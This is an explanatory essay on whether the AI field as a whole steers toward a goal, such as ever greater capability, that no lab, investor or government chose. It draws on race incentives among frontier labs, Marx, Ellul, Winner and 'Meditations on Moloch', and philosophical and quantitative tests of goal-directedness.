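# Does AI Development Have a Goal That Nobody Chose?

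## What the claim says and where it came from

Some writers on technology claim that AI development as a whole pushes toward a goal that no company, government or researcher chose. They usually have in mind ever greater capability, meaning what AI models can do in tests or in real work. The claim is about the whole field, which includes the firms, researchers, investors, chip suppliers and governments that together produce advanced AI. It comes from older arguments about markets and machines escaping human control. People use it to mean several different things, one of them close to a truism and another extraordinary.

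Events in 2026 made the claim harder to dismiss. The heads of rival frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, said publicly that progress was too fast but, apart from short delays, carried on. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, summed up the position of such leaders as fear of a race they are trying to win.

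This may be less puzzling than it seems, because a person can want everyone to slow down without wanting to slow down alone. The 1,171 employees of frontier labs who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) gave roughly this explanation, writing that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Others doubt that the leaders are sincere. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and startups cannot. If Sacks is right, the leaders just want to win and there is nothing to explain. But that is more plausible for a chief executive than for a thousand employees of competing companies.

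### Who makes up the field

Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could in theory slow their models at any time. The effect of a slowdown by one lab would depend on what everyone else controls.

- Frontier labs decide which models to train, how much computing to spend on them and when to release them. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four as the biggest: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Meta, Microsoft and several Chinese companies also build advanced models.
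- Researchers and engineers control their own labour, which the labs compete for. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had decided them. Almost without fail, he writes, the other companies then became much more interested in that practice.
- Investors supply the money and can withhold it. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in September 2026, though OpenAI then said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work.
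- Chip suppliers decide who gets the processors that training requires, and in what order.
- Governments write the law, restrict exports of chips, and take sides. According to Huamani and Chan, competition among American labs has had the blessing of a White House that does not want to lose its lead over China. Amodei treats that lead as the upper limit on how far labs in democracies can slow down.

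Nobody on this list sets the overall pace of AI development. A national government comes closest because it can bind every lab in its own territory, but its authority does not extend to labs abroad.

### Incentives, equilibria and feedback loops

An incentive is whatever makes one course of action better for an actor than another. The benefit can be money, standing, military security or the survival of a firm. Incentives influence even people who dislike the results, so the leaders' regrets do not by themselves settle the question.

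An equilibrium is a situation in which no actor can do better by changing course alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each choose to go fast or slow. If both go slow, each gets 3. If both go fast, each gets 2, because the risks are higher and neither has gained on the other. If only one goes fast, it gets 4 and the slow one gets 1. Each lab therefore does better by going fast, whether its rival goes slow (4 instead of 3) or fast (2 instead of 1). So both go fast and get 2, although both would have preferred 3. Neither lab chose that result, because each chose only its own speed.

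The result depends on the payoffs chosen. If going fast against a slow rival brought only 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because accidents would hurt the fast lab, a lab facing a slow rival would rather stay slow. Going slow together would then be an equilibrium too, alongside going fast together, and the labs' difficulty would be trusting each other. Much of the disagreement about AI races is over which set of payoffs is closer to the truth.

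A feedback loop is a process whose output returns as its input. Negative feedback counteracts changes, as when a thermostat turns on the heating after a room cools. Positive feedback amplifies them, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. An AI lab is in a positive feedback loop when it sells access to a better model and spends the revenue on chips to train an even better one. Amodei describes a more direct loop, in which AI systems help build the next generation of AI systems. He thinks this loop has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

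Positive feedback, like the microphone's, moves a system further and faster in the direction it was already going, but it doesn't bring the system back after a disturbance. To show that the field has a goal, one would need evidence that some part of it corrects for disturbances, as a thermostat does. Rapid growth isn't enough, because it is evidence only of positive feedback.

### Four readings

"AI development has a goal" can mean at least four things, and someone who wants a different outcome would need to respond very differently to each.

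The weakest reading is a shared aim, where many actors happen to want the same thing. Thousands of drivers heading for the coast on a hot Saturday may look organised, but each of them simply wants to swim. If AI development is like this, the remedy is to persuade enough executives, investors and officials that more capability is not worth having at this speed. This reading fits the phrase "a goal nobody chose" poorly, since nearly everyone involved would have chosen the goal.

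Drift is steady movement in one direction that doesn't require anyone to want it. English speakers have been giving up the word "whom" for generations, though none of them set out to abolish it. If schools revived the word for a while, the decline would then resume from wherever the revival had left it, because no force would return usage to the earlier trend. Someone who wants a different outcome can therefore have a lasting effect. If a drifting field is delayed by six months, it stays six months behind where it would have been.

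On the steering reading, a collective goal is an outcome that a system of many actors steers toward, whether or not any of them wants it. When a bakery closes, for example, the one across the road bakes more or a new one opens, so the neighbourhood still gets bread although no official is responsible for supplying it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch's "robust agent-agnostic processes" are a version of the same idea. If the field steers toward capability in this way, closing one lab or changing its chief executive's mind achieves little, because rivals hire the staff and serve the customers. A reformer has to change whatever makes it worthwhile for rivals to step in.

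The strongest reading, agency, is that the AI field is an agent with aims of its own. A housing co-operative is a group that plausibly has such aims. If its members vote to replace the roof, over the objections of some, and hire a roofer, it makes sense to say that the co-operative wanted a new roof. People can also write to a co-operative, bargain with it or sue it. If the AI field were like that, critics would look for the place where it makes decisions and argue their case there, and they might also expect it to plan around opposition. But it is hard to name any place where the field as a whole makes decisions.

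The readings run from weak to strong, but they are partly independent. A field could steer toward an outcome that none of its members wants, so steering does not require a shared aim. Evidence of drift is only weak evidence of steering, since both would produce a rising line on a chart. Arguments about AI often move from such a chart to claims about what the field wants, and the shift is easy to miss because the word "goal" is used for drift, steering and shared aims alike.

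### What makes an argument grounded

An argument for any of the four readings is grounded if every link in it names a present cause that someone could observe. For example, someone might claim that a lab started a training run early because customers had moved to a rival's model, revenue had dropped and investors had complained. Each step leaves evidence in invoices, accounts, board minutes or schedules. The claim may still be false, but grounding it lets an outsider find that out. The claim that "the lab started early because superintelligence is coming" is not grounded, because a future event cannot cause an earlier one.

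"The lab started early because its managers expect superintelligence" is an acceptable explanation. Expectations exist now, in people's minds and budgets, and even mistaken ones can strongly influence what people do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a line in which the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make the general point that technology may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has real consequences.

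The best-known ungrounded account comes from the British philosopher Nick Land, who sees capital as an intelligence assembling itself. In a 1993 essay, Land called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future", a phrase that d'Ancona, in *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, traces to a belief in causes that work backwards in time. Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* also describes commerce and industry stimulating each other in a runaway loop, a claim that can be checked by ordinary means without assuming backward causation.

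Grounded accounts need not treat the outcome as fixed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but also that emerging technologies develop in the direction that makes money. These claims are consistent because regulation changes which uses are profitable.

### From Marx to Moloch

The idea is much older than AI. In 1867 Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, compared two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn and buys clothes with the proceeds. Marx writes this as C–M–C, from commodity to money to commodity, and it ends when the peasant has the clothes. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, the original sum plus an increment. The £110 is a sum of money just as the £100 was, so the merchant has the same reason to increase it, and Marx concludes that "the circulation of capital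 has therefore no limits."

In the step that matters most here, whoever holds the money takes on its expansion as a personal aim and, in so far as he does, functions as "capital personified". The German text calls value in this process an *automatisches Subjekt*, an automatic subject, which the older English translation softens to "automatically active character". Marx thereby added an explanation of where shared aims can come from. The motive comes from the position, so a new owner in the same position will tend to behave like the old one. The circuit itself is a positive loop and supports drift. Although Marx called value a subject, he did not think that history had purposes. Langdon Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, approvingly quotes his line "History is nothing but the activity of men in pursuit of their ends".

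A lab that raises money, buys chips, sells access to a model and raises more money fits the formula reasonably well. A lab fits it less well when it gives up revenue for other reasons, as Amodei says Anthropic has done many times. M–C–M′ also describes the growth of money, so capability would grow along with it only as long as capability sells.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave efficiency the role that Marx had given money. In *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), he used the word "technique" for the whole body of efficient methods, in offices and armies as much as in factories. He used "automatism" for the idea that once people can calculate which method works best, that method is adopted, whoever is nominally choosing. He used "self-augmentation" for the idea that improvements lead to further improvements through the small contributions of many people who plan nothing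 together. Automatism is a steering claim, since replacing the person who chooses leaves the result the same. It also applies where Marx's circuit does not, such as in a defence ministry, which compares methods without selling anything.

Ellul wrote, "Technique's own internal necessities are determinative," but he asserted this more than he showed it, and nobody can observe a necessity that belongs to technique. A version that could be checked, lab by lab, is that engineers compare methods by measured results and managers adopt the better one. This is probably often true, but not always.

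Winner, an American political theorist, wanted to keep what was right in Marx and Ellul without their claim of inevitability. His best evidence is a case from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region of Finland for fishing trips, and the Skolt Sámi, who lived by herding reindeer, soon began using snowmobiles for work. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The reindeer went wild, and after that only organised groups on snowmobiles could corral them. Herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines, so they sold their reindeer and left herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became a hierarchical one.

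Winner stresses that the herders chose the snowmobile but none of the changes that followed. He distinguishes real choices from adaptive responses to conditions that earlier choices have created, and the case shows how one leads to the other. Once the reindeer were wild, a family could hardly keep to skis and dogsleds, whatever it thought of the new way of life. Winner also used the term "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio highlights in its excerpt from the book, to describe how people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have.

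Winner called the overall picture "technological drift", by which he meant many currents of innovation moving in a number of directions toward "highly uncertain destinations", not a steady drift in one direction. His book strongly supports the "nobody chose" half of the claim about AI but hardly supports the "goal" half, because it argues that technology may have no objective behind it.

The version that AI researchers know best is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about AI, ranks it among this century's most influential pieces of writing for people in the field. The essay describes multipolar traps, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has an incentive not to. Alexander imagines rats on an island who spend their spare time making art. When food runs short, the rats who give up art to look for food survive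 a little more often. After enough generations, no rat makes art, and the survivors are no better fed than before. More generally, competitors who sacrifice some value for an advantage replace those who refuse, until every remaining competitor has made the same sacrifice and none has an advantage.

Alexander added replacement to the incentives that Marx had described. A rat or firm that resists the incentive does not stop the process, because it drops out and another takes its place. Of all the sources in this lineage, this argument gives the clearest support for steering, but it gives no support for agency. Alexander names the process after Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, but explains that picturing the system as an agent helps show how unlike an agent it is.

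The argument also depends on how intense the competition is. Alexander lists things that can keep a trap from closing, including spare resources, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination through law or custom. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a post on the blog Nintil, objects that his pessimism assumes people are wholly selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish would remove much of it. The objection seems weak for the starving rats, because generosity dies out among them. It is stronger for firms with money to spare, which can keep to a costly principle for years before a rival replaces them. Amodei goes further and argues that rivalry can also raise standards, because recruits and customers may prefer the more careful company. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which also produces outcomes that nobody intends.

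## Choosing a test for whether a system has a goal

People often describe things that cannot think as if they had goals, saying that a heating system "tries" to keep the house at 20 degrees or that a plant "looks for" the light. Since the 1940s, engineers, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed tests for when such descriptions are more than figures of speech. A system can pass one test and fail another, so someone who picks the test after looking at the system can get almost any answer.

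The people who devised these tests mostly had animals, machines or single AI programs in mind. The closest work on groups is about groups of AI systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that such groups could develop goals that can't be ascribed to any one member, and they list theories of emergent goals among the subjects that still need research. Applying the tests to a field of competing companies therefore takes some adaptation.

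### Control: disturb it and see whether it recovers

The earliest of these tests came from work on air defence. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces a short paper they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth back to that work. The paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

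Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admitted that this was vague and made it more precise using negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A homing torpedo has a purpose in this sense because it turns when its target ship turns. A clock does not, because its hands do not move toward any final condition, even though its movement is orderly and a clockmaker built it for a reason.

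Nagel (1977), in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, discussed two signs of a goal-directed system. Persistence means the system returns to its course after a disturbance. Plasticity means it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. To test for these signs, an observer names the end state in advance, disturbs the system and watches whether it still reaches that state. A thermostat passes because it brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window in January, and it reaches 20 whether the room started at 12 degrees or at 17.

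A marble in a bowl also passes the test. It rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and it gets there from any point on the rim, but hardly anyone would say that reaching the bottom is the marble's goal.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could have answered this objection, since they confined purpose to active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. The marble is passive because the hand that pushed it up the side supplied all the energy for its descent. This distinction is little help with AI development, because a field full of people, money and electricity is active whether or not it has a goal.

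Nagel instead required that the parts doing the correcting be independent of one another. The marble's position in the bowl fixes the force that pulls it back, so nobody can change one without changing the other. A thermostat's sensor, switch and heater are independent because an electrician can cut the wire between them and leave each in working order. Nagel's answer applies better to AI. If customers leave a lab that slows down, and losing them makes the lab speed up again, the customers' contracts act like the thermostat's wire, and one can ask what would happen without them.

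William James had used obstacles to make a similar distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet. Like the filings, a marble that meets a ridge halfway down the bowl stops there. Getting around an obstacle is better evidence of a goal than falling back into place.

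How much the marble comparison matters depends on what one wants to know. The two labs in the earlier example, each better off going fast whatever the other does, behave much like marbles. If a regulator persuades one of them to slow down and then stops watching, it speeds up again. For someone trying to slow AI down, this is as frustrating as a thermostat that keeps undoing a change in temperature, and the remedy is to change the payoffs. But speeding up again is weak evidence that the pair has a goal. A field that lost access to chips and reached the same capability through more efficient training would be stronger evidence.

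The control test can also miss real goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues note that a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim once the strike has begun. They also describe patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient plainly has a goal and is correcting for errors, but overcorrects. AI development might also look aimless if it overcorrected, alternating between pauses and sprints.

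### Prediction: does assuming a goal help?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett described predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and would act rationally on them. He thought that a system has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behavior well, and that there is nothing more to having them. By this test, a chess computer has the goal of winning, because an opponent can predict its moves far better by assuming that it is trying to win than by tracing the currents in its circuits.

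Applying the test properly means comparing two predictions, one that assumes the goal and one that doesn't. Without that comparison, the strategy could seem to work on everything. For example, one could predict that a lectern will stay where it is because it wants to. Dennett answered that this adds nothing, because everyone could already predict that the lectern would stay put. The marble fails the test for the same reason, since elementary physics is enough to predict its path.

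Dennett also imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would foresee exactly how the broker's fingers dial a telephone to order shares, but they might not notice that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. If so, they would have missed a real pattern even though all their predictions were correct. A collective goal in AI development, if there is one, would be a pattern of this kind, and we would see it in what stays the same when the people change.

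In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett suggested that a pattern is real if someone can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The pattern can have exceptions, as long as the description plus a list of exceptions is still shorter than the full list. Dennett accepted that two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no further fact that makes one of them right. Applied to AI, the test might support "the field pursues capability" and "the field pursues revenue" about equally well.

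### Origin: why is it there?

Philosophers of biology have often looked to a thing's history instead. Larry Wright argued in "Functions" (1973) that the function of a thing is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. In Ruth Millikan's related account, *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a thing's function is what its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. This account handles failure well, because a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, although it would fail a test based on its present behaviour.

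The test is whether the effects of earlier examples help explain why later ones exist. If nobody chose the goal, the explanation cannot be a designer's intention, so it must involve selection or something like it. For example, a way of organising research may have spread from lab to lab because labs that used it produced better models, which would give the practice a function. This would not obviously give the field as a whole a function, because there is only one field of AI development and it did not descend from a population of competing fields.

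The philosopher Christopher Boorse gave a counterexample to Wright's formula. A hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist who would have repaired it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so the formula implies that releasing gas is the leak's function, which is absurd. Similarly, a bad practice might survive in an industry only because it drives out the people who would have ended it, but few would call driving them out the purpose of the practice.

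Millikan's version has a different drawback. If lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a living person, the copy's heart would have no function by her definition, because it has no ancestors. Millikan accepted this sort of result. But the copy's heart would work as well as any other, so a test based only on ancestry would mislead someone who wants to predict what a system will do next.

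### Causation: would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

A system can produce a perfect result by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. To rule out such accidents, they define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock won't adapt if someone widens the pipe, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit will change it once it learns that its customers have become more sensitive to price.

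They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25 per cent of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. Watching the mouse choose right doesn't show whether it is after the cheese or turning right out of habit. To find out, an experimenter can put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. A mouse that was after the cheese will switch to the left, but one that turned right out of habit will keep turning right.

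The thermostat, which passed the control test, fails this one. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, which brings the causal test close to the origin test. The verdict therefore also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For example, a lab's long-term contract for chips cannot adapt, but a system that includes the managers who signed it can.

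The AI field would pass this test too easily. If larger training runs stopped producing better models, labs would presumably move their money to other methods, and the field's behaviour would change. That would show that labs have goals, which nobody doubts, but not that the field has one. Similarly, if the police closed the main road to the coast, the drivers would find another and the beach would still fill up, because each of them wanted to swim. Adaptation is evidence of a collective goal only when the members' own goals don't already explain it.

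### Measurement: ten decisions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) combines several of these ideas in a score. It starts from Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when doing so helps predict the system's behaviour, and it measures how much a given goal helps. For each level of skill at pursuing the goal, from hopeless to perfect, the method builds a model that achieves that level on average and is otherwise as random as possible, so that it adds no other assumptions. The score is based on how much better the best of these models predicts what the system did than a model that chooses at random.

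The score for a prediction is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect prediction and more negative for worse ones. In the paper's example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best goal model scores −0.50 per decision on average and the random model scores −0.69, so assuming a goal improves the score by 0.19. For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, the improvement is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

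A simplified version of the measure compares two models of a system's choices. Suppose a system faces ten decisions between a faster and a slower option, and takes the faster one nine times. A coin-flip model gives each option a probability of 0.5, so it scores 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.93. A model on which the system aims for speed and succeeds with probability 0.9 scores 9 × ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 = −3.25. The gain is 3.68, so the choices are about 40 times as probable under the speed model as under the coin-flip model.

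If the faster option was also the more profitable one in all ten decisions, a model that takes revenue as the goal makes the same predictions as the speed model and has the same gain. The same is true for any other goal that favors the same ten options, such as copying a competitor or pleasing a minister. Ten more decisions of the same kind would double every model's gain without helping to tell the goals apart. Only decisions in which the faster option is not the more profitable one can distinguish speed from revenue. If two of the ten decisions had been like that, and the system had chosen the faster option both times, the revenue model would have predicted seven choices correctly instead of nine.

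| Model | Choices predicted | Score | Gain over a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | no preference | −6.93 | 0 |
| Speed | 9 of 10 | −3.25 | 3.68 |
| Revenue, if it always agrees with speed | 9 of 10 | −3.25 | 3.68 |
| Revenue, if it disagrees with speed twice | 7 of 10 | −6.11 | 0.82 |

The last row assumes a success probability of 0.7, the value that best fits seven correct choices out of ten, just as 0.9 best fits nine. Fitting the probability afterwards raises every model's score a little. A fair coin that landed heads seven times would also give the model "aiming for heads" a gain of 0.82, so a gain of that size is very weak evidence of a goal. Nine or more heads would come up in only about one in 93 runs of ten flips. The measure also ignores the sign of the preference, so a system that took the slower option nine times would score as high for goal-directedness with respect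 to speed as one that took the faster option nine times. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest counting such cases as negative.

They also proved a result that makes it harder to show that AI development is aimed at capability. Suppose that labs care only about revenue, but their decisions affect revenue only through capability. Their decisions will then appear at least as goal-directed toward capability as toward revenue, so their choices alone cannot show whether capability is an end in itself or only a means to revenue.

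Evidence for a goal is also weaker when the goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best behaviour for a simulated agent on a small grid, then repeated this with larger and larger areas for it to reach. The measured goal-directedness toward the area fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have reached it. "More capability than last year" is a very broad goal. If nearly any way of spending money on AI would achieve it, achieving it is poor evidence that AI development has that goal. A narrower candidate, such as the fastest improvement that the supply of chips allows, is easier to refute and would be better supported if it passed the test.

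Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and they see no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more detailed version of it. Their example of two mice is closer to the situation of AI labs. Each mouse can watch the other, so if one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues' method assumes a single decision-maker whose surroundings do not respond strategically. Other methods drop this assumption, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

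Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. That seems right, but they also allow that such measures can be useful, and two people who agree on a list of decisions and two candidate goals can still find out which goal predicts the decisions better. A more practical problem for AI development is that the full calculation requires running different behaviours in the same environment, and nobody can rerun the history of the field. Researchers can still compare each proposed goal with named rivals.

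Another possible test is to look inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tried a simple version by training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks. They then trained a classifier to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned, and it did no better than guessing. The experiment was small, and raw weights are about the hardest place to look. Labs are much easier to examine because managers write memos and boards keep minutes. But those documents record what a lab's members want, and the question is whether the field is heading somewhere they don't want it to go.

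### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

Many people skip all of this and use the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. The British management consultant Stafford Beer used the phrase from his book *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) onward, including in a 2001 address at the University of Valladolid, published as *What is cybernetics?* (2002). Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer will work out a system's purpose from its actions. This is sensible advice for a consultant. Systems regularly fail to do what clients say they are for, so it is better to start from what happens.

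Beer knew that the idea could produce odd results. He lived in west Wales, forty miles from a mainline station, and the local train was noisy and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling. He thought such examples, even if absurd, supported his point that the observer assigns the purpose.

Dash (2024), in *Systems*, uses the slogan in a stronger sense and recommends starting from the assumption that a system's outputs are precisely what it was designed to produce. This assumption presupposes a designer, so it cannot be the starting point for a claim about a goal that nobody chose. It also does not distinguish purposes from side effects. AI development produces both more capable models and demand for electricity, and under the slogan both are equally its purpose.

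Scott Alexander, whose essay on Moloch popularized a similar idea, attacked the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" (POSIWID) in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (2025). His main argument relies on prediction. A cancer hospital cures about two-thirds of its patients, but its managers would not welcome a plan to bring the rate back down after a good year, as they would if its purpose were to cure exactly that share. We can predict what they will do by assuming that the goal is to cure as many patients as possible, although the hospital constantly falls short of it. In the same way, anyone trying to predict what Iran's intelligence service will do should assume that it is trying to keep Israeli agents out, even though it keeps failing.

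Aashish Reddy replied in *Come On Scott Alexander* (2025) that goals belong to individuals and purposes belong to systems. Founders, managers and staff often want different things, and an average of their wishes may be something none of them wants. Reddy agrees that the slogan fails for the hospital, because cancer is so hard to cure that no reorganisation would let the hospital cure everyone. He thinks the slogan works where incentives produce the outcome. A civil service that says it wants rapid change but rewards caution could get different results by changing what it rewards, so its behaviour is a fair guide to its purpose.

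This distinction is useful but doesn't settle much about AI. Incentives do push labs toward speed. But the civil service's behaviour looks purposeful partly because the government above it could change the rewards and so far has not. Nobody is in that position in the AI field. One could say that the field's incentives produce rapid progress without adding that rapid progress is its purpose.

The most relevant exchange is about systems that nobody designed. A reader, Jared Peterson, cited the systems theorist Donella Meadows, who thought observers should deduce a system's purpose from its behaviour. Peterson added that some systems seem to work toward goals that no one intended, and adapt when people push against them. Alexander accepted this way of talking about undesigned systems with no humans in them. When another reader brought up Moloch, he agreed the subject was worth discussing but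 doubted that "purpose" was the right word. Two countries may be in a nuclear arms race, he objected, but it is strange to call the race the purpose of the two-country system.

His discussion of homelessness in San Francisco gives a better reason for caution. Some groups there build shelters, while others, citing homeless people's rights, fight to stop the police from forcing people into them. Their efforts partly cancel out, and homelessness continues. Treating both as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness hides the conflict that explains the result. Some people in the AI field also work against each other, so attributing a single goal to the whole field could easily hide more than it explains.

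Alexander's objection to the word seems less important than Peterson's remark about pushing back. Whether an arms race counts as a purpose is partly a question of English usage. Peterson's remark raises the factual question of whether the race recovers after one side disarms a little, which matters to anyone who wants to stop it.

### Four checks for the AI field

No single test is good enough for a field made up of firms, investors and governments, but parts of them can be combined. A combined test would disturb the system, as in the control test, and replace the people in it, as in Dennett's broker example. It would also compare predictions, as in the measurement test, but with a tougher baseline than a coin flip, because almost any assumed goal gives better predictions of what AI labs do than a coin. A fair baseline is a forecast based on what the members want and the situation they are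 in.

Suppose someone who knew only the members' aims and incentives could also have predicted nine of the ten choices in the ten-decision example. That forecast would score −3.25, and the collective goal would add nothing to it. If that person could have predicted only seven, for a score of −6.11, using the collective goal would have improved the score by 2.86. A forecaster with perfect knowledge of every member might never need a collective goal, just as the Martians never need to mention brokers. Real forecasters know much less, and members join and leave. A collective goal is most useful if it still predicts well after the members have changed.

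These considerations suggest four checks. Passing all of them would support the steering reading, but the field would also need some joint procedure for making decisions to be an agent.

- Steady direction. Capability, or whatever else someone proposes as the objective, keeps moving the same way for years and through changes of leadership. Mere drift passes this check too, so failing it counts against the claim but passing it proves little.
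- Compensation. After a disturbance the field makes up the lost ground. Suppose that a measure of capability rises ten points a month and everyone stops for six months. If it then rises at ten points a month again, the field stays 60 points behind, as drift would predict. If it rises at 20 points a month until it has caught up, something may have corrected for the delay, unless the labs were only releasing work they had finished during the stop.
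- Substitution. A lab, an executive or an investor withdraws, others take over the role, and the outcome stays the same. A shared aim can pass this check as well, since the beach still fills up when one driver turns back.
- Better prediction than the members' own aims give. The proposed goal, stated in advance, forecasts what the field will do more accurately than the members' aims and incentives do. The most informative cases are those in which the members want one thing and the proposed goal requires another.

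## Naming the objective the field might be pursuing

The four checks work only with a named objective, because nobody can tell whether the field has returned to its course after a disturbance without first deciding what that course is. Writers on AI have suggested at least five candidates: higher capability, profit, the replacement of human labour, more computing power, and being first to build human-level AI. All five have tended to advance together, so evidence for one is often equally good evidence for another.

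It also matters whether someone names the objective before or after looking at the decisions. Suppose a critic looks back at ten decisions by AI labs and tries out objectives until one fits. A single unrelated objective would match nine or more of the decisions by luck about once in 93 attempts, like the fair coin in the earlier example. But a critic who tries 20 unrelated objectives has a chance of 1 − (92/93)²⁰, or about 19 per cent, of finding at least one that fits that well. The real chance is probably higher, because the critic also chooses which decisions to count. The critic can avoid this problem by writing down the objective, and what would refute it, before looking at the next case.

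### Capability

Capability is the most common candidate. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* both treat its growth as hard to slow. A test can track capability only until models approach the highest score they can realistically get. For several years the best-known test of language models was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the scores of successive OpenAI models: 32.4 per cent for GPT-2, 43.9 for GPT-3, 86.4 for GPT-4 and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. AI companies then stopped reporting their MMLU results. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly get above 93 per cent without cheating.

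Labs dropped MMLU just when they were doing best on it, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted high scores for their own sake. They seem to have used the test as a sign of something broader, and to have lost interest once it could no longer distinguish between models. This is evidence against the objective being high scores on any particular test, but not against it being capability in general.

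Pretraining loss is a broader measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces, and proposes perplexity as a measure that all developers could share.

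OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, measured on code it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for the evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

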